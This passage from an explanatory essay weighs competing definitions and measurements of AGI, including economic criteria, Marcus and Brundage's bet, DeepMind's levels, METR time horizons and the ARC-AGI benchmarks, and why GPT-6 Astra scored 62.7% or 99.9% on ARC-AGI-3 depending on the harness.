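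A more basic reply is that paid work is the wrong measure of intelligence. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If governments doubled nurses' pay, physical care would make up more of the economy's valuable work, and every language model would be further from AGI without having changed. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish economic value from intelligence, noting that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent.

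This is a good reply for people who use "AGI" to mean a kind of mind. OpenAI can't easily use it, because its Charter sets the economic condition, and Astra's result on AutomationBench doesn't come close to showing that Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

### LeCun on learning from text

Yann LeCun, one of the computer scientists who developed modern neural networks, thinks language models learn in the wrong way. In his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he asked how a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice when machines need so much more. He answered that the teenager already has a world model, an internal picture of how things behave, and uses it to predict the results of an action. A learner knows without trying it that taking a bend too fast will end badly. LeCun proposed machines that would build such models largely by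 watching the world. They would predict the important features of what happens next rather than every detail, and choose actions by comparing the predicted results.

In lectures, LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to be unreliable because they write one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that a model can't recover is doubtful. Newer models check and revise their work, and they could hardly have produced long olympiad proofs if they couldn't recover from mistakes.

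LeCun also estimates that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. This supports his view that text leaves out much of what people learn from, but it also weakens the complaint that people learn from far less data than machines do.

Khoja and Hiscott cite a test of the world-model argument, Meta's IntPhys 2 benchmark, in which models judge whether the events in videos are physically plausible. In October 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance, as LeCun would expect. Khoja and Hiscott reply that ordinary engineering may well produce large improvements. Developers have also trained newer models on images and sound, so "only from text" no longer describes them accurately. If these models come to do well on such videos, LeCun's case against them will be much weaker.

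*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that language models have made no progress on hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization or reliability. This is a stronger claim than LeCun's argument requires, and Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzles make it hard to accept. But *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises the possibility that learning from a few examples is several skills rather than one. Spotting the rule in a puzzle, learning to drive and settling into a new job may have little in common, so Astra's success at puzzles might not carry over to a workplace.

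### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, took a more practical approach and bet on what AI would be able to do. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI when they published the terms on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027, he wins:

1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
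2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the New York Times, without hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert, without just joining existing code together.
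7. Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and non-fiction books with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

If Brundage wins, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. The two men describe four of the tasks as ones that ordinary adults might manage, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. Eight successes must therefore include at least two of the hardest four. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in robots.

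A panel of judges will decide whether a system could do each task with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task can count even if nobody has tried it. Several systems can divide the tasks among them, but there can't be a completely separate system for each task.

By December 2026, the evidence was strongest for the tasks on video games and proofs. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 resemble small games without instructions, so Astra's results suggest that it can learn new games quickly, but they don't show that it could master almost any commercial game. OpenAI says that Astra converted the proposed Navier–Stokes solution into a form that software could check. One proof isn't enough, because a later clarification of the bet suggests testing a system on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring success on all 20.

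The Navier–Stokes solution is the obvious candidate for a Nobel-caliber discovery, if independent checks confirm it. The judges would also have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery.

Evidence on the easier tasks is less direct. GPT-5 got full marks for reading comprehension on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, but one of their sample questions asks about the length of a battery's warranty, which is much easier than explaining a character's motives. It earned one of four points for visual working memory, a category that includes answering questions about a long film. Its zero for hallucinations is evidence against its ability to write obituaries and legal briefs, though a system could look up the facts for either. On programming, AGI Society cites OpenAI's figure of 57.9% for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, which falls short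 of "reliably". No benchmark can settle whether a book or screenplay deserves a prize.

These results don't establish eight successes, but Brundage has until the end of 2027. In January 2025, long before Astra, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, objects that several of the tasks in Marcus's bet look more like superintelligence than AGI. This is fair, since hardly anyone could write a prizewinning book, and a person who can't is still generally intelligent. Forrester also accuses Marcus of helping to develop one definition of AGI and then shifting the debate to the demands in his bet. But the bet is about ten months older than the definition, so he didn't invent a stricter test after Astra appeared.

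If Marcus wins his bet with Brundage, that would not prove that AGI hasn't been reached. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but not that a system with fewer successes lacks it.

### Every ability, or enough of them?

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. He is very probably right. But Chen and colleagues could agree with him and still say that AGI exists, because their definition requires only "almost all" cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks for every ability, and compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. The main disagreement is whether one missing ability can disqualify a system that does well nearly everywhere else.

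After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he could still hold a conversation and scored above average on an intelligence test. Few people would deny that he had general intelligence, yet if his memory were scored as zero, the geometric mean of his ability scores would also be zero. However, Molaison depended on care for the rest of his life. His case shows that someone can be intelligent without forming new memories, but it doesn't show that such a person can do almost everything that others can.

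Chen and colleagues' definition requires a model to do "almost all" of what people do, so they can't dismiss memory as one gap among many abilities. Memory is a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' list, but a teacher needs it to follow a pupil's progress, and a manager needs it to run a six-month project. If notes and long conversations let a model do such work, its score of zero on memory matters little. If they don't, the model fails at far more than a tenth of what people do and doesn't meet Chen and colleagues' definition. Giving current systems whole projects that last for weeks would help to settle this and be more informative than another exam.

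## The case against a single AGI threshold

There may be no correct answer to whether AGI requires every human ability or almost all of them, because people chose these definitions and could have chosen others. Some researchers conclude that "has AGI been reached?" has no useful yes-or-no answer. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, in Scientific American, that machines reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions but still lack essential abilities by others. He also distinguishes how well a system performs from how many things it can do. Goertzel told him that the human level is "an arbitrary point" on the way to machines that surpass people.

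### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) turned this distinction into a grid with six levels of performance and two degrees of generality, narrow and general. A narrow system does one clearly defined kind of task, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

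| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Online platforms where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | Better than half of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
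| 4. Exceptional | Better than 99% of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system is placed at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of September 2023 to be Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore placed the chatbots at Level 1, "Emerging AGI".

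Morris and colleagues match the 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig to Level 1 of the grid, most other definitions of AGI to Level 2, and the OpenAI Charter to Level 4. Someone who thinks AGI arrived in 2023 and someone still waiting for AGI as the Charter defines it could therefore agree about everything current systems can do.

But the grid replaces one threshold with five, and it is hard to say when a system has crossed any of them. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and declined to say what share of tasks a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high and probably short of 100%. They also wrote that a system can be denied a level if someone finds tasks that people can typically do and it can't. By that rule, Walsh's examples of tasks that are trivial for an eight-year-old could keep a system at Level 1 indefinitely.

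Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees its own five-level scale, ranging from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. None of the levels was labelled AGI, so OpenAI could report progress without saying where AGI begins.

### Separate scores for separate abilities

Morris and Legg also contributed to Google DeepMind's later proposal, which gives a system ten scores and no overall level. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties:

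- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning
- problem solving
- social cognition

Testers would first give the system a broad set of private tasks for each faculty, and an independent group would check the tasks and results. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they would work out what percentage of those adults the system beat on each faculty.

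A system's percentile depends heavily on which people it is compared with. Suppose 5% of adults can program, and a system programs better than half of that 5%. The 2023 method counts only people with the skill, so it puts the system at the 50th percentile. In a representative sample of adults, the same system is above the 97th percentile because it also beats the 95% who can't program.

Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Abilities tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but most people would still fall below the median on at least one. A system could therefore fall below the median on some faculties and still have a better profile than a typical person.

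So far the proposal is a plan for measurement, and the published profiles describe three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition on the data-science site Kaggle to build the missing tests.

### Should researchers stop aiming for AGI?

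Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should give up AGI as its guiding goal rather than try to measure it better. They describe six problems that they think talk of AGI makes worse. The first is an illusion of consensus, in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word.

Forrester called GPT-6 Astra "competent AGI", by which it means a system that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Morris and colleagues use "Competent AGI" for Level 2 of their scale, which requires a system to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. A manager who read both could easily think that Forrester had confirmed Level 2, when it had applied a much weaker condition.

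The second problem is bad science, because no experiment can refute a claim without a definite meaning. The third is that definitions of AGI present choices about values as technical ones. Defining intelligence as doing paid work, for instance, is partly a judgement about what matters. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that money and prestige push researchers towards goals with little merit, such as the top score on a popular benchmark. Calling a system "general" lets developers put off saying what it is for, which makes it hard to test whether it works. Experts from other fields and the people these systems will affect have little say in what gets built.

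They recommend replacing AGI with many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. They concede that they can't rule out a better definition solving these problems, but they argue that people want AGI as a goal mainly because it promises one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word has gathered so much hype that no careful definition could fix it.

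The argument is stronger against AGI as a research goal than against AGI as a description. Benchmark-chasing and vague claims would probably continue if everyone dropped the term, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't measure how much the term worsens them. A question can also be meaningful even if it makes a poor research goal. For example, "Is this place a city?" is a bad guide for a town planner, but the answer for London is clearly yes.

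A more practical objection is that some decisions require a threshold. A regulator has to know which systems a rule covers, and two people who bet on AGI need to know who has won. Morris and colleagues say one reason to define AGI is to give policymakers clear criteria, and some people use the term for the point at which extreme risks begin. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a field may occasionally need strong agreement on one goal, as with climate change.

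Many of these decisions require a threshold, but it doesn't have to be AGI. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, which Business Standard describes as finding unknown weaknesses and building working attacks on well-defended systems largely without help. OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed it and restricted the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. OpenAI didn't need to decide whether Astra was generally intelligent to do this. A specific threshold is usually better for such decisions because it concerns the ability that creates the risk, although it doesn't help people who have already written "AGI" into a bet or a contract.

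### How long a task can it do?

Some measures have no threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a system is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system can work for two hours.

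Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR times people on each task, runs each model about eight times on the same task, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only half an hour.

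*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the 50% horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

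The trouble is that METR has too few long tasks. Those in the original set took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR needs tasks that a model often fails to find the point at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose the set has five 16-hour tasks and nothing longer, and b is again 1. Based on those five tasks alone, a model that solves three has a horizon of 24 hours, and solving just one more raises the estimate to 64 hours.

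METR's update of 20 November 2026 also covers abilities that "are getting harder to measure", according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse when the work called for judgement. They designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

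These results make it risky to treat the horizon as a measure of general ability. METR's original tasks were all software engineering or research. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tasks a computer can mark automatically are also neater than real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data on real research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

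The trend is still more reliable than any single value. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people's times would change each model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The chart is better evidence that systems are improving quickly than that a particular system can do a day's work.

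### One number from many benchmarks

The broader Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. It can compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from enough other models link those benchmarks. A model that scores 60% on a very hard benchmark can rank above one that scores 90% on an easy one.

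According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra leads the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The overall score is an average, so it doesn't show this difference.

An index score can rank Astra against other models, but a score of 166 doesn't show how Astra compares with a person. Someone could declare that AGI begins at 170 or at a horizon of one month, but would have to defend that choice with an argument about what people can do. Neither measure can show whether AGI has arrived without an argument about how to define the term.

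### GPT-6 Astra against six criteria

A week after Astra's release, AGI Society compared it against many proposed tests, noting that no test of AGI is generally accepted. For Turing's imitation game, its table lists "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models. This is too generous to Astra. GPT-4.5 passed with one prompt and failed with another, so its pass can't show what a different model would do. The table below uses only Astra's own results.

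| Criterion | Astra's own results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test: pass for a human in conversation | None cited | Not tested |
| OpenAI Charter: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, another test of office work | Undefined |
| Ten-ability score: match a well-educated adult on every ability | No published score | Not tested |
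| Levels of AGI, Level 2: match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Strong results in several fields, but no agreed set of tasks | Undefined |
| Marcus and Brundage: complete eight of ten tasks | One proof converted into a form that software can check | Not tested |
| ARC-AGI-3: match people at unfamiliar puzzles | 99.9% with one harness, 62.7% with another | Met with the first, not met with the second |

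"Undefined" doesn't mean that Astra almost qualifies. Its AutomationBench score is poor evidence that it meets the Charter's condition, however that condition is read. On the Levels of AGI grid, Astra is plainly above Level 1 in mathematics. Whether it has reached Level 2 overall depends on what "most cognitive tasks" includes, which Morris and colleagues did not specify.

The ten-ability row is empty because Hendrycks and colleagues published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces remarks in which Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in the bet, and that he would like to see Astra try. He has money on the outcome, but no panel has ruled that an AI has succeeded at any of the tasks.

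The proposed Navier–Stokes proof doesn't belong in Astra's row because another OpenAI model produced it. It could still help Brundage win the bet, even if Astra never completes eight tasks itself, because the tasks can be split among several systems.

Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ because of the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, while another harness preserved its reasoning between requests. Even the higher score shows only that Astra passed a puzzle test, not that it reached AGI. Live Science reports that ARC Prize itself cautions that its closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world.

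The table partly supports those who reject a single threshold, because no single verdict fits all six rows. But three of the rows lack a verdict because nobody has run the tests, not because the criteria are vague. Researchers could rerun Jones and Bergen's experiment with Astra as a witness, grade Astra on the ten abilities, and give it the tasks in the bet. Testing can't settle the Charter's criterion until OpenAI says which work counts.

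## How the ARC-AGI scores were read as signs of AGI

ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra has two scores, is the third version of a puzzle benchmark that François Chollet began in 2019, when he was a researcher at Google. High scores on the first and third versions led people to say that AGI had arrived or was close. Both times, ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, disagreed and was planning a harder test.

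### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. They can make a program as good at chess as they like this way without making it better at anything else. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start and how unfamiliar the tasks are. Suppose two people reach the same standard at a strange card game, one after five rounds and the other after 500. If neither had played anything similar, the first has shown more intelligence by this definition.

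Based on this idea, ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a sympathetic commentary on Chollet's paper, doubts that efficient learning is everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as a sign of intelligence.

Chollet's first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few examples in which the same rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In this made-up puzzle, letters stand for colours and dots for empty cells:

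```
            Input        Output

Example 1   R . . .      . . . .
            . . B B      . . R R
            . . B B      . . R R
            . . . .      . . . .

Example 2   . G G .      . Y Y .
            . G . .      . Y . .
            . . . .      . . . .
            . . . Y      . . . .

Test        B . . .
            . . . R         ?
            . . R R
            . . . R
```

In both examples the larger shape takes the colour of the single cell, and the single cell disappears. The answer to the test is therefore the same T-shaped figure in blue (B), with the top left corner empty. Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. People solve a typical one in about 30 seconds and need only basic knowledge, such as what counts as one object. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle so that memorised answers don't help.

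### o3 and the first claims

ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for about five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved roughly 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations, and the best contest entry of 2024 reached 53.5%. Language models that answered immediately did badly.

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a "Breakthrough High Score" by OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. o3 solved 75.7% of a set of unpublished puzzles at about $20 each, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much computing. At the same rate, the second run would have cost about $3,400 per puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 ARC Prize had paid people. The higher score passed the 85% required for ARC Prize's grand prize, but o3 was far too expensive to qualify.

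Many people online took o3's ARC-AGI score to mean that AGI had arrived. Chollet thought o3 was a real advance, but he replied that passing ARC-AGI does not amount to achieving AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected o3 to score below 30% on the next version of the test, even with the expensive setting, while a smart person would still score above 95%. He said AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

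A later result supports his caution. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model trained from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one processor, and it solved about 76% of the benchmark's public test puzzles. That score nearly matches the one from o3's cheaper run, though on different puzzles. Yet nobody would call a program that only solves grid puzzles generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the worry that Chollet's approach of building a test around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles and little else.

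An ARC-AGI score is stronger evidence of general ability when it comes from a model that can also write essays and programs than when it comes from a system built only for the puzzles. But OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public ARC puzzles, so the format wasn't new to it.

### The second version, from 3% to 95%

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new test still used grid puzzles but had harder rules, some of which required several steps in sequence. People took about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3 scored 3.0% in May, and treats any score below 5% as probably noise.

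Chollet's prediction was right. The May figures are for the o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, running at medium effort. That version scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, so the drop to 3% was from 53%, not 87.5%. A model that could solve about half of the old puzzles could solve almost none of the new ones, which suggests that it had learned something narrower than how to work out unfamiliar rules.

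The second version stayed difficult for about 16 months, until OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for Astra in September, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, from November, at 95.8%. Specialised systems also reached similar scores. The best contest entry had scored 24% in 2025, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% with a program that runs without an internet connection.

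Some of this improvement probably came from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. The paper also reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" in its reasoning while solving a puzzle. Green is the correct colour for the number 3 in ARC puzzles, but the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code. Gemini had evidently been trained on ARC material, though this can't show how much the practice raised its score.

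If developers did train on lookalike puzzles, part of their systems' skill came from that practice, in the way that Chollet had described in 2019. A percentage of correct answers doesn't measure how much training or computing was needed to produce them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

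### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use some combination of five keys, an undo key and clicks on cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones.

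Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private. It uses 55 of them to score commercial models and reserves the rest for its competition.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who had never played the game. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the model took, the level's score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 40. Then h/a is 0.5, and squaring it gives a score of 25%. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline would score 1%, but ARC Prize stops a model after five times the baseline.

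Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. If the model takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the last level and matches it on the other four, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25)/15, or 75%. If it takes twice as many actions on the first level instead, it scores 95%. If it matches the baseline on the first four levels but never finishes the last, it scores 67%.

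Finishing a level in fewer actions than the baseline earns some extra credit, which can make up for using more actions on another level. Each game's score is capped at 100%, but a model can reach 100% without matching people on every level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time without lowering its score.

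ARC Prize had ten people try each game and kept it if at least two of them finished every level, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who gave up or got stuck don't affect it. A typical tester would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Alberto, in the July 2026 commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that humans reliably score above 90%, but that seems to describe people who finish the games.

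### From 0.50% to 62.7%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best launch score, 0.50%. ARC Prize had first published lower scores under a stricter rule. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original baseline was the second-best of the ten human players, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. The revised rule doubled Opus 4.6's score from 0.25% and put it first, although none of these models could really play the games.

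Scores changed little for a few months. Alberto recounts that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. Scores then rose very quickly. The table gives scores on the private games with ARC Prize's Standard harness and, where available, its Provider Adapter harness.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | — |
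| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report on the results that ARC Prize announced on 4 December. ARC Prize's own list gives 97.7% for Fable 5.2, which is almost certainly an adapter score too, since the list shows the adapter scores for Argon and GPT-6.2.

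ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump in score to better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that training on similar games could also explain it, because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. A partial check comes from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 worked out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his benchmark can't show what Anthropic used.

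This matters for Chollet's definition because ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience a model needs inside each new game but doesn't count how many similar games it may have practised on beforehand. A person who has spent thousands of hours on puzzle games would have the same advantage, but ARC Prize didn't select its testers for experience.

### Why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize published both scores on the day OpenAI released Astra. The Standard harness keeps only the notes in the model's visible replies, while the Provider Adapter also keeps the private reasoning the model produces before it replies.

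The adapter stores that reasoning in a form only the provider can read. It also uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation by summarising it instead of cutting off the beginning.

OpenAI had argued for these two features before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again after every action, because the official harness discarded its reasoning. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With both features on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

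OpenAI argues that the second set-up shows what the model can really do. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT works this way for ordinary customers. The human testers also remembered what they had just been thinking. In OpenAI's view, removing that memory from the model makes the comparison with people less fair, and the adapter gives the model nothing specific to these games.

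The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet largely accepted this. He considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer, but objects to software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but found it acceptable as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and cost.

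There is good evidence for the distinction. ARC Prize reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness from Duke University and 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The Duke researchers had built strategies that worked for some games but didn't transfer to others. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report almost perfect scores for a harness that has models write each game's rules as a program and test it. But they measured those scores themselves on the public games. When a game went badly, they also reran it with another model or setting and kept the better result.

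The argument for the Standard harness is that it gives every model the same simple conditions. With adapters, a company can gain points through better software for managing conversations, and outsiders can't read the reasoning that the adapters preserve. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own visible notes. Choosing what to write down is a useful ability, and some models seem better at it than others. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 by 11 points with the Standard harness but loses by two with adapters, so their ranking depends on the harness.

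Comparing scores from the two harnesses can badly exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, including in the site's own coverage, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. Nobody has published Sol's score on the private games with an adapter, but its 38.3% on the public games suggests it would score well above 7.8%.

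ARC Prize's results at different levels of reasoning effort partly support OpenAI's explanation.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. This would make sense if the harness discarded private reasoning, because a model without it has to put more of its work in the replies, which carry over. But Astra also scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, and it should have had little private reasoning to preserve at that setting. Much of the adapter's advantage therefore probably comes from how it handles long conversations.

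The 99.9% score is the better measure of how well Astra learns a new game under normal conditions. Astra with its adapter is a system that customers can use, just as GPT-4.5 with its persona was the system that passed the Turing test. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. Even 62.7% may be above the average person's score, since OpenAI estimates that people average 48% on the public games, which are easier.

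### What a perfect score proves

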